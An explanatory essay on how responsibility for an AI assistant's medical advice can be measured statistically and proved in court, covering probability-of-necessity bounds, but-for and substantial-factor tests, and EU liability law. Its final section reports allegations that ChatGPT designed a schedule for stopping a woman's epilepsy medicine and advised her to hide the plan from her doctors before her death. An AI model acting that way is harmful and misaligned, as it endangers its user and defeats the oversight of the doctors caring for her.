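The Shapley value is useful when people have to divide a fixed sum, and the degree of responsibility is useful when they want to know how close each adviser came to making the difference. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected beforehand, given what they knew or ought to have known. Suppose a company's assistant gives bad advice that is enough to persuade a patient, and the company thought there was a 50% chance that a doctor would independently give the same advice and also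 be persuasive enough. The company's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the doctor did so and 1 if not, so its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1, or 3/4.

People don't necessarily assign blame this way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which judgments of cause and blame also depended on who intended the harm and how much autonomy the AI had. A later section covers courts' own rules for cases with several sufficient causes.

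The best way to compare products is by their effect on the people who will use them. Suppose a rival assistant raises the scan rate from 10% to 50% among patients without a doctor, but only from 50% to 55% among patients with one. Its Shapley value is 22.5 points, compared with 20 for the original, yet it adds only half as much as the original for patients who have a doctor. If more than two thirds of patients see a doctor, the original adds more scans overall.

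*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an AI that is more accurate on its own doesn't necessarily improve a person's decisions more. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a human and an AI each detect 70% of cases and give false alarms for 1% of healthy people. One alarm, considered by itself, raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If their errors are independent, alarms from both raise it to about 83%. If the AI always made the same mistakes as the human, its alarm would add no information.

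## Can an average effect show what caused one person's decision?

We can calculate an adviser's degree of responsibility only if we know what the patient would have done without each adviser, and for a real patient nobody knows this. The best evidence is usually a trial on other people, which gives an average effect. That average can hide opposite effects on different people.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, give the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds in a trial. Ann took it and is healthy. The same trial results could come from different effects on individual children. If the medicine cures every child who would otherwise be ill and harms every child who would otherwise be well, it certainly helped Ann. If it helps one child in three and does nothing for the others, half of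 the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, so the chance that it helped Ann is 1 in 2.

The scan example has the same problem. Among patients who see the doctor, the assistant raises the number of scans from 50 to 60 per hundred. In both of the groups that the opening section used to explain the table, the assistant put nobody off. But some people dislike being told what to do by a machine, and a patient who had accepted the doctor's advice might read the assistant's explanation and start to worry about radiation. Each column below describes a hundred patients who would produce exactly the same trial results:

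| | Assistant puts nobody off | Assistant puts 20 off | Assistant puts 40 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Have the scan only with the assistant** | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| **Have the scan only without the assistant** | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **Have the scan either way** | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| **Refuse either way** | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **Share of the 60 scans that depended on the assistant** | 17% | 50% | 83% |

### The probability of necessity

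The last row of the table is the *probability of necessity*, the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure that preceded it. Here the exposure is the assistant's advice and the outcome is the scan.

The probability that a treatment caused an outcome that has already happened can be very different from the probability that matters when deciding whether to have the treatment. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, use Nordic data on a Covid vaccine and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. A 20-year-old who has the vaccine has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of developing myocarditis within 28 days. But if they do develop it, the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 97%, because the condition is so rare in people who haven't had the vaccine.

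"At least" is typical of these answers. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the limits that data place on the probability of necessity. Let *p* be the share of patients who have the scan with the assistant and *q* the share who have it without. If patients are randomly assigned, then

lower bound = (*p* − *q*) / *p*, or 0 if *q* is larger than *p*

upper bound = the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*, divided by *p*

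The lower bound holds because the assistant must have persuaded at least *p* − *q* of the patients to produce the rise. The upper bound holds because every patient it persuaded belongs to two groups, those who had the scan with the assistant and those who would have refused the scan without the assistant, so the persuaded patients can't outnumber either group.

For patients who see the doctor, the lower bound is (60 − 50) / 60, or 1/6, and the upper bound is 50 / 60, or 5/6. For patients who don't, the lower bound is (40 − 10) / 40, or 3/4, and the upper bound is 1. So if a patient consulted only the assistant and had the scan, the assistant was probably necessary. If the patient also saw the doctor, we can learn very little from the trial about whether the assistant was necessary.

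A larger trial would not narrow the range of 1/6 to 5/6, because the calculation already treats the percentages as exact. Percentages from a real trial have sampling error, which makes the bounds uncertain too. With 770 patients, enough to detect the 10-point effect, the 95% interval for the lower bound would run from about 5% to 27%.

When the patient sees the doctor, scans are only 1.2 times as common with the assistant as without it, yet the probability of necessity could be as high as 5/6. A ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above one half, and courts have often used a doubled risk as a test. But a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below one half, as Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) point out in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*.

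### If the assistant never puts anyone off

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that an exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. In the scan example, it means that no patient would have the scan without the assistant but refuse it after hearing the assistant's advice. Only the first column of the table satisfies this assumption, so under monotonicity the probability of necessity equals its lower bound of 1/6.

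The lower bound is also the *excess fraction*, the share of cases in an exposed group beyond the number expected without the exposure. Of the 60 scans among patients with both advisers, we would expect 50 without the assistant, so 10 of the 60 are excess. Tian and Pearl note that people who treat this fraction as a probability of causation rarely state the assumptions this requires, monotonicity and no confounding.

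Monotonicity is hard to check because it concerns each person's outcomes both with and without exposure, and nobody can observe both. It may be reasonable to assume that a poison never protects anyone, but an argument that persuades one patient can easily put off another. Even a small violation matters a good deal. If the assistant puts off 5 patients in a hundred, it must have persuaded 15 to produce the same average effect of 10 points, and the probability of necessity rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

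### Why the fractions don't add up

The doctor's excess fraction among patients who hear from both advisers is (60 − 40) / 60, or 1/3. The two advisers together raise the number of scans from 10 to 60, so their joint excess fraction is 5/6. But their separate fractions, 1/6 and 1/3, add up to only 1/2. If advice puts nobody off having a scan, the remaining 1/3 could be the twenty patients who would have a scan on either adviser's recommendation alone, but not without advice.

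The fractions can also add up to more than the joint figure. In the lung cancer data from the opening section, the risk for people exposed to both smoking and asbestos was 4.5%. Without asbestos it would have been 0.95%, so the excess fraction for asbestos is 79%. For smoking it is 85%. These add up to 164%, because many cases needed both exposures and count toward both fractions.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, point out that if each responsible party paid its own fraction of a victim's loss, the victim could receive more than the whole loss. In the scan example, the same rule would lead to too little compensation. They suggest paying for each shared case once and splitting the cost, but they regard the size of each party's share as a legal question that can't be answered from the data.

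### Outcomes that would have happened later

Greenland and Robins mainly argue that an excess fraction is not, in general, the probability that the exposure caused a given case. They imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation by a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when we would expect 18 cases without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

The radiation may have caused six of the 24 leukemia cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or it may have brought leukemia forward by five years in everyone who was going to get it, in which case it harmed all 24 soldiers. Without the radiation, six of them would have fallen ill after the 20 years were up, and the other 18 within the 20 years but five years later than they did. The number of cases is the same either way, and studying more soldiers would not show which account is right.

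Rabies among Americans born in 1860 is an extreme example. It killed everyone who developed symptoms, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so rabies has an excess fraction of zero over that period.

Advice can easily affect only the timing of a decision, since people often put off decisions they will eventually make. Suppose that, without the assistant, 50 of 100 patients would have a scan within three months and another 10 would have one in the fourth month. The assistant brings every scan forward by a month. A trial that counts scans at three months would show 60 instead of 50, an excess fraction of 1/6, although the assistant affected the timing of all 60. A trial that counts them after a year would show no effect. The probability of necessity has the same limitation, because 50 of these 60 patients would have had a scan within three months anyway.

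Another example is the patient who booked a scan the evening before the doctor recommended it. The doctor's advice was a backup cause. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain that backup causes can make a true cause appear to have no effect. Backups are more common when the two causes share an ingredient, which in one of their examples raises the proportion of people with a backup cause from 6.4% to 16%. For advice, the shared ingredient could be a general willingness to do what advisers recommend.

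If only the final choice matters, the excess fraction still correctly measures the number of extra scans. But if the patient may have a brain bleed, a month's delay could matter more than anything else. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring time directly, for instance as years of life lost. A trial could similarly estimate how many days earlier patients have their scans on average, but not how much delay a particular patient avoided.

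People often overlook these distinctions in practice. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) describes equating the two quantities without qualification as one of expert witnesses' most common errors, and reports that the error has entered legal precedents and legislation.

### Evidence about the individual

Physical evidence can sometimes nearly settle what caused a single event. Höfler's *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) gives the example of an expert matching a bullet to a gun. Persuasion leaves no such physical evidence, but a record of what the patient thought before the chat can narrow the bounds a great deal if a trial recorded the same thing about its participants.

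Suppose the trial asks every patient, after the doctor's appointment and before any chat, whether they are leaning toward the scan or against it. Half lean each way. These invented results give the same overall averages of 50% and 60% as before:

| Patient's first opinion | Scans without the assistant | Scans with the assistant | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaning toward the scan** | 90% | 94% | 4% to 11% |
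| **Leaning against the scan** | 10% | 26% | 62% to 100% |
| **Not recorded for this patient** | 50% | 60% | 17% to 30% |

If a patient was already leaning toward the scan, the assistant was very unlikely to have been necessary for that decision. Only 10% of these patients would have refused the scan without the assistant, so it can account for at most 10 of every 94 scans they had. If the patient was leaning against the scan, the assistant was probably necessary.

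The trial's records can lower the upper bound even if nobody asked this particular patient which way they were leaning. In a hundred patients, the assistant could have persuaded at most 5 of those leaning toward the scan and 13 of those leaning against it, or 18 of the 60 who had scans. The upper bound on the probability that the assistant caused this patient's scan therefore falls from 83% to 30%. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, similarly uses background measurements to derive narrower bounds.

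If a patient changes their mind right after the chat, that is further evidence that the chat caused their decision. Suppose that 20% of the patients leaning against the scan say right after the chat that they now want it, while nobody in the comparison group changes their mind over the same period. Of the patients who change their minds, 90% have the scan, compared with 10% of the others. Assume that the chat can affect the scan only through this immediate change of mind, and that nothing else, such as worsening pain, makes people both change their minds and have the scan. Then the probability of necessity is at least 89% for a patient who changed their mind and had the scan. It is zero for a patient who was still against the scan after the chat but had it anyway.

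The 89% figure depends heavily on nobody in the comparison group changing their mind. If 5% did and the overall scan rates stayed the same, the lower bound would be about 74%. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* shows that evidence of this kind is usually better at ruling a cause out than at proving one. In Ann's case, confirming every step in an endless chain of similar steps between the medicine and her health would raise the lower bound only from 50% to 58%.

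The doctor's notes can provide a first opinion that doesn't depend on the patient's memory. A note that the patient refused the scan the day before the chat suggests that the doctor's advice was not enough at that point, while a signed referral suggests that it was. If the patient saw the doctor after the chat, the notes may instead record that the patient asked for a scan because of what the assistant said. Even with these notes, judging the assistant's influence requires knowing how often patients with similar notes have the scan without an assistant.

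The patient must also be comparable with the people in the trial, who did not choose whether to get the assistant. Musio and Dawid show how wrong an analysis can be if it ignores confounding. In their example, an exposure raises the chance of an outcome from 20% to 80% in half the population and lowers it from 80% to 20% in the other half. Most of the people who choose the exposure are in the half whose risk it raises. The outcome occurs in 68% of both the exposed and the unexposed. Ignoring the two halves gives a probability of necessity between 0% and 47%, but the correct range is 71% to 100%.

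### Combining a trial with ordinary records

Records of what people choose for themselves can correct part of this problem. Suppose that, outside the trial, 40 of every 100 patients who see the doctor also use the assistant. Of these users, 32 have the scan, compared with 24 of the 60 non-users. The trial shows that 50 of the 100 would have the scan if nobody used the assistant. The non-users account for 24 of those 50, so 26 of the users must be people who would have the scan even without the assistant.

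Of the 40 users, 32 have the scan and 26 would have had it without the assistant. At least 6 of the 32 scans therefore depended on the assistant, and at most 14 did, because only 14 users would have refused without it. The probability of necessity for someone who chose to use the assistant is between 19% and 44%, a much narrower range than 17% to 83%. Comparing the scan rates of users and non-users (80% and 40%) would have suggested 50%, which is too high.

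Tian and Pearl illustrate the method with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5%. In ordinary life, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to produce this result. Combining trial and observational data usually gives a range for the probability instead of a single value.

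They also proved that tightening their bounds requires further assumptions or data. Their formulas cover outcomes with two possible values, but *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves the equivalent result for outcomes with any number of possible values. A researcher could therefore distinguish between patients who have the scan now, wait or refuse.

Combining the trial with the records also partly tests monotonicity. If the assistant never deters anyone from having a scan, the scan rate in ordinary life has to lie between the trial's two rates. The 56% in the example lies between 50% and 60%, which is consistent with monotonicity but doesn't prove it. A rate outside that range would mean either that the assistant deters some people or that the trial and the records describe different populations.

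The calculation requires that the trial and the records cover the same kind of patient, and that the assistant has the same effect on people who choose it as it would if a researcher assigned it to them. Someone who opens a chatbot because they are frightened may describe their symptoms more fully, and listen more closely, than someone following a trial's instructions. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think the necessary conditions will almost never hold in practice.

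### Can anyone test the answer?

Dawid and Senn also object to basing treatment decisions on what would have happened to an individual. A doctor who wants as many patients as possible to recover needs only the recovery rates with and without the treatment. If similar patients recover 49% of the time with it and 21% without it, the doctor should treat them all, even though the treatment could harm up to 21% of them. Any rule that led the doctor to treat fewer would reduce the number of recoveries.

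This is a good argument for a health service that is deciding whether to offer an assistant. It doesn't help a family asking whether a chatbot changed a relative's decision, because their question is about the past. In *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, Dawid and his coauthors accept that such questions seem to require some counterfactual reasoning, but warn that the questions may not have a well-determined answer.

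Dawid and Senn doubt that there is any fact about what a patient would have done without the assistant, unless the universe is fully deterministic. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) traces the dispute to Pearl's view, which Dawid rejects, that a probabilistic model can always be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables. Beckers and others have recently developed ways to assign probabilities to counterfactuals without making the model deterministic.

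The dispute can affect the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a patient who had the scan with the assistant would not have had it otherwise. Suppose identical patients each have a 60% chance of having the scan with the assistant and a 50% chance without it. If the chance events in the two cases are independent, the probability of necessity is 50%. If the same chance events, such as a cancelled appointment or a bad night's sleep, would have had the same influence in both cases, it could be as low as 17%. No trial could distinguish these possibilities, because both would produce the same scan rates.

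The disagreement shrinks when the records make a patient's behavior easier to predict. For patients who were already leaning toward the scan, the same two assumptions give 10% and 4%, so the assistant probably wasn't necessary under either assumption.

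## What must a claimant prove about causation?

Courts have to decide cases even when nobody can know what a person would have done without an assistant. Suppose a doctor recommends a scan to a patient with a severe headache. An assistant tells the patient that the scan is unnecessary, the patient refuses it, and an undetected brain bleed leaves the patient disabled. To win damages from the company behind the assistant, the patient has to prove two causal links: one from the assistant's advice to the refusal, and one from the refusal to the disability. (Whether the company was careless, or its product defective, is a separate question.)

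A claim can fail solely because the claimant does not prove that the decision caused the harm. In *Doull v. Foster*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 2021, the trial jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, but that this had not caused the patient's death. A defense expert had testified that the disease was already months old, so an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

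### More likely than not

In US civil cases, the claimant must usually show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, cites rulings that claimants don't have to rule out every other explanation, but that the judge must decide for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced".

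A claimant must usually prove a *but-for cause*, one without which the harm would not have happened. This is the general test in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the US law of compensation for wrongs that many courts follow. In statistical terms, the probability of necessity must be above one half.

Because the test is about the harm, it depends on the chance that both links hold. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the patient would have had the scan without the assistant's advice, and a 60% chance that the scan would then have prevented the disability. Each link is more likely than not, but the chance that both hold is only 42%. A jury might find for the patient if it considered the links one at a time, but would not if it multiplied the probabilities.

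The test also removes only the wrongful conduct. In the California instruction, "conduct" means the culpable act or the product defect, so the right comparison is with the same assistant without the defect. A trial that withholds the assistant altogether measures its marginal influence, which can give a court a different answer. Suppose a doctor recommends a scan to 100 patients, and 30 would refuse it with no assistant, 50 with the defective assistant, and 20 with a sound one that encouraged them to listen to the doctor. Compared with no assistant, 20 of the 50 refusals are excess, or 40%. Compared with a sound assistant, 30 are, or 60%. If the defective assistant never leads anyone to accept a scan they would otherwise have refused, these percentages are also the probabilities of necessity, and only the second exceeds the 50% a claimant needs to prove causation.

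### When several advisers influenced the decision

An assistant can be a but-for cause even if other people also influenced the decision. If a patient refuses a scan only because both an assistant and a sister advise against it, each of them is a but-for cause. Under a California jury instruction (Judicial Council of California, 2026, July supplement), negligent defendants who played a substantial part in causing the harm remain responsible for it even if someone or something else did too.

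The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination. If two carelessly started fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire is a but-for cause, so neither person who started one would be liable. Section 27 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, avoids this result by counting each act as a cause if, without the other, it would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time. Sebok (2024) discusses how the rule extends to cases where one of the two causes is innocent. An assistant's careless advice could therefore count as a cause even if a doctor had taken due care in giving the same advice.

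California courts use a different phrase, *substantial factor*, for anything that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, unless its contribution was remote or trivial. The result is usually the same as under a but-for test, despite wording that sounds easier to satisfy, because judges can add to the definition that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. They leave out this addition when independent causes operated at the same time and each was enough to cause the harm. The Massachusetts court found the phrase so confusing that it abandoned it and followed the Restatement.

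The Massachusetts court also described cases with several sufficient causes as exceedingly rare. They may be more common with advice, because advisers who rely on the same guidelines often say the same thing. The rule could then decide the case. Suppose that a scan is unnecessary, that an assistant and a doctor both carelessly urge it, and that it injures the patient. In the original scan example, 60 of every 100 patients have the scan after hearing from both advisers. A trial can't distinguish between the two mixtures of patients that the opening section described:

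| Patients who have the scan after hearing from both | Nobody needs to hear it from both | Ten need to hear it from both |
|---|---|---|
| **Would not have it without the assistant** | 10 | 10 |
| **Would have it on either adviser's word** | 20 | 30 |
| **Would have it on the doctor's word only, or with no advice** | 30 | 20 |
| **Chance that the assistant is a but-for cause** | 17% | 17% |
| **Chance that it is a cause once section 27 applies** | 50% | 67% |

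The patient loses under the but-for test in both columns. With section 27, the patient wins in the right-hand column but still loses in the left-hand one, where the probabilities are evenly balanced.

If the doctor urged the scan only because the patient arrived with the assistant's recommendation, the assistant would be an ordinary but-for cause, because removing it would remove the doctor's advice too. If a patient sues two careless advisers and can prove that at least one of them caused the harm, but not which, then under the Restatement the burden of proof shifts to the advisers, and each has to show that it was not the cause.

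### Why some courts ask for a doubled risk

Many courts in drug and chemical cases have applied studies of groups to individual claimants by using the *relative risk*, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by its rate among unexposed people. If the relative risk is *R*, the excess fraction is (*R* − 1) / *R*, which is above one half when *R* is above 2. Courts have reasoned that an exposure that more than doubles the risk probably caused a given exposed person's disease.

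Courts can use this reasoning to let a case go ahead or to throw one out. The American Law Institute supports only the first use, in a comment reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*. It accepts a more than doubled risk as enough for a case to reach a jury, if the studies are sound and the claimant resembles the people in them. But it calls requiring every claimant to show a doubled risk "usually inappropriate", because other evidence can make causation more or less likely in a particular case.

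For example, suppose 30 of 100 patients refuse a scan when they have no assistant, and 45 of 100 refuse when they have one. The relative risk is 1.5, and the excess fraction is one third. But suppose 20 patients in each group refuse because of cost, and the claimant's insurance would have paid for the whole scan. That leaves 25 refusals with the assistant, of which 15 are excess, so the excess fraction for patients like the claimant is 60%.

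A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely, because the excess fraction can miss harms that an exposure brought forward or prevented in other people. When a relative risk above 2 comes from ordinary records, confounding alone can produce it, as it did among the patients who doubted their doctors, so it doesn't prove causation.

Requiring a minimum relative risk would be especially hard on people who consulted several advisers. If half of all similar patients would have made the same decision without the assistant, the relative risk cannot exceed 2, even if all of them make that decision with it. Yet the probability of necessity could still be well above one half.

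The Institute's comment also covers claimants exposed to two wrongful risks. In one illustration, a laboratory worker develops a disease after using two solvents. Neither solvent alone raises the risk enough to prove causation, but together they do, and both manufacturers can be liable. A patient who received careless advice from both an assistant and a doctor might make a similar argument, but the illustration is about toxic substances, and courts may not extend it to advice.

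### Later acts and shared fault

A but-for cause isn't always enough for liability. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* quotes section 29 of the Restatement, under which people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Suppose the patient with the headache stays at home on the assistant's advice and is injured when the building catches fire. The advice is a but-for cause of the injury, but it was careless because of the risk of a brain bleed, not a fire.

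A company may also argue that someone else's later conduct should relieve it of liability. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), it has to prove four things:

- The other person acted after the company did.
- A reasonable person would consider that act a highly unusual response to the situation.
- The company had no reason to expect the other person to act wrongfully.
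- The resulting harm was of a different kind from the harm that the company's own conduct could have been expected to cause.

A doctor's mistake before the chat therefore can't be a superseding cause, and an ordinary mistake afterwards usually won't be one, because it is foreseeable that patients with delayed diagnoses will meet doctors who make mistakes. The Third Restatement drops the term but, according to Open Casebook, reaches much the same conclusions.

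The user's own decision always comes between an assistant's advice and the harm. This shouldn't usually break the chain of causation, since an adviser can expect people to act on advice. But courts have traditionally treated suicide differently. Many regard it as an independent act that ends the liability of anyone whose negligence came before it. *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* reports that courts are still usually reluctant to impose liability in negligence cases, with a slight trend toward applying ordinary principles.

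The exceptions vary between states. In an opinion available on FindLaw, Georgia's Supreme Court recognized only two, one for a wrongful act that causes someone to die by suicide in a rage or frenzy or from an uncontrollable impulse, and one for special relationships. Tennessee has four, according to Day on Torts' *Suicide and Foreseeability*: the defendant's conduct foreseeably caused the mental condition that led to the death, the person who died was in custody, the defendant had a special relationship with them, or the defendant supplied the means. A claim over an assistant could raise several of these, and a court would have to decide whether a long series of conversations can be a special relationship and whether information counts as means.

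South Carolina has no such general rule. Its Supreme Court, as quoted in HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*, asks whether the suicide was foreseeable, as it would for any other harm. Toomey (2023) argues that the Third Restatement's focus on risk should make liability possible in some suicide cases. That seems right when a precaution exists to prevent self-harm, because the death then results from the risk that made omitting it wrongful. The claimant would still need to prove factual causation, which may be very hard if the person had been at risk for years.

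If several people were at fault, the court divides responsibility among them. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a worker has lung cancer after exposure to asbestos and cigarettes. Asbestos multiplied his risk by 5, smoking by 12 and the two together by 60, so a jury could find that both were causes. If his smoking was negligent, the jury divides responsibility between him and the asbestos company. Otherwise, the company's liability isn't reduced.

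Shares of liability do not measure causal influence. A doctor whose advice was reasonable but wrong takes no share, however much the advice influenced the patient. If a jury finds a patient 20% responsible for ignoring a doctor's repeated warnings, a $1 million award typically falls to $800,000, regardless of how easily the assistant persuaded the patient.

### When a doctor stands between the company and the patient

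Under the *learned-intermediary rule*, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug has a duty to warn the prescribing doctor, not the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, and decides whether the patient can get it. To prove causation, a claimant who says that a warning was inadequate has traditionally had to show that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision. The claim fails if the doctor already knew the risk or would have prescribed the drug anyway.

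California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy. A patient can now prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed a stronger warning on to the patient and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The patient's decision is therefore part of the causal question, as the user's decision is in a claim over an AI assistant.

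The rule is a poor fit for an assistant that talks directly to patients. The assistant's maker can put a warning in the conversation, and usually doesn't know which doctor the patient will see, if any. New Jersey's Supreme Court made a similar point about drugs in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), when it declined to give the rule's usual protection to companies that advertise to consumers. Patients also need a doctor's agreement to get a prescription but can refuse a scan without it, so a doctor can't reliably stop them from following an assistant's advice to do nothing.

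The rule fits better when only a doctor can carry out the advice, as with the prescriptions and tests in the Sichuan trial. The trial's results suggest that the doctors weren't a fully independent check on the chatbot, which would weaken a company's argument that their judgment protected patients from its mistakes. The rule fits best with a system whose output goes only to the doctor.

Doctors may also have legal reasons to follow an AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analyzed answers from 1,202 US adults, 248 German doctors and 1,358 German adults. Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed by chemotherapy after a doctor had consulted the hospital's AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose and whether the doctor accepted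 the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings, arranged by the dose that the patient received:

| Dose | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| **Standard** | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
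| **Nonstandard** | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| **Nonstandard** | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose. German doctors gave its support significant weight only when the dose was nonstandard, while German adults did so only when the dose was standard. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI.

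The study also reports that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent, but its test counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. For US adults, that is about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice that the study treats as important. For German doctors, the data are consistent with a difference of up to about 0.7 points in favor of accepting nonstandard advice. The doctor consulted an AI in every group, so the study can't show whether using one is safer than not using one.

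The study doesn't show how people judge causation either, because the researchers told participants that causation was not in dispute. It bears on whether advisers are independent. If doctors expect others to judge them more harshly for contradicting an AI, they may be less willing to correct one, and a patient who consults both may hear the same mistake twice.

### Laws that change the burden of proof

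California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't change what the claimant must prove, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes larger changes. Claimants have to prove a defect but not carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December that year, and can also cover older assistants that are substantially modified by a later update.

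The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but its preamble excludes information such as the content of an e-book. A company might argue that an assistant's answer is information, while a claimant might argue that the defect lies in the software that produced it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the older directive, that wrong health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. An assistant is easier to treat as defective than a newspaper, because it generates the advice for a particular user. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to property, so someone who loses money on an assistant's investment advice can't use it.

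A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose what it must, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can also request evidence from the claimant, which could include messages about a doctor's advice. National law governs access to records that the doctor holds.

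Claimants normally still have to prove causation, but the court must presume it in two situations:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- Proof would be excessively difficult despite the disclosure, and the claimant shows that causation is likely.

The company can rebut either presumption. As an example of excessive difficulty, the European Union describes a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

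Both presumptions apply to the whole chain from defect to damage, so in principle they could cover the step from advice to decision. They may help less there in practice, because typical results are hard to establish when few courts have decided similar cases. Doubt about what a patient would otherwise have done is also not a technical problem, although technical and scientific complexity are only the directive's leading examples of what can make proof difficult. A company could try to rebut a presumption with a doctor's note showing that the patient had refused the scan before opening the chat.

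Under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce the company's liability to a claimant who has established causation. A doctor's careless advice would therefore not reduce the patient's compensation from the company, although the company might recover some of the money from the doctor under national law. The patient's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had led to an AI's output, but claimants would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm. The preamble excluded cases in which an AI only gave advice that a person considered before acting, on the grounds that AI makes causation no harder to prove in such cases. That is partly fair, since nobody can observe what a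 patient would have done without a human adviser either. But a doctor usually gives advice once or twice and keeps notes, while an assistant may have talked to the patient every day for months.

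## How do lawsuits over chatbots treat the other influences on the user?

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, exchanged more than 270,000 messages with ChatGPT in the three years before her death in February 2026 at age 31. On 27 October 2026 her parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine, lamotrigine, and helped her hide the plan from her doctors. But Wan also had her own reasons for wanting to stop, and her father had urged her to listen to her doctors.

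### What is known about Bowen Wan's death

The fullest account is a New York Times investigation based on her complete chat history, which The Straits Times reprinted as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) summarizes it in Chinese, and ИноСМИ's *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026) translates part of it into Russian.

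Wan's earlier medicines had stopped working, and she sometimes had more than one seizure a day. As her doctors raised the dose of lamotrigine, her seizures fell to several a month, but she felt that it slowed her speech and thinking. In November 2025 Amazon told her it was laying her off. She needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States and was afraid of failing the interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose.

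Cara (2026), in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describe the parents' complaint. Some of its statements rest on much firmer evidence than others:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| **ChatGPT wrote a schedule that took her dose to zero in about 25 days** | Chat log |
| **It advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January** | Chat log, as quoted in the complaint |
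| **She declined a blood test that would have shown the falling drug level** | Complaint |
| **After her death, the drug level in her blood was about a fifth of the bottom of the laboratory's stated range** | Postmortem test, as reported in the complaint |
| **She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy** | Medical examiner |
| **ChatGPT's advice led her to stop, and stopping contributed to her death** | Her parents' allegation |

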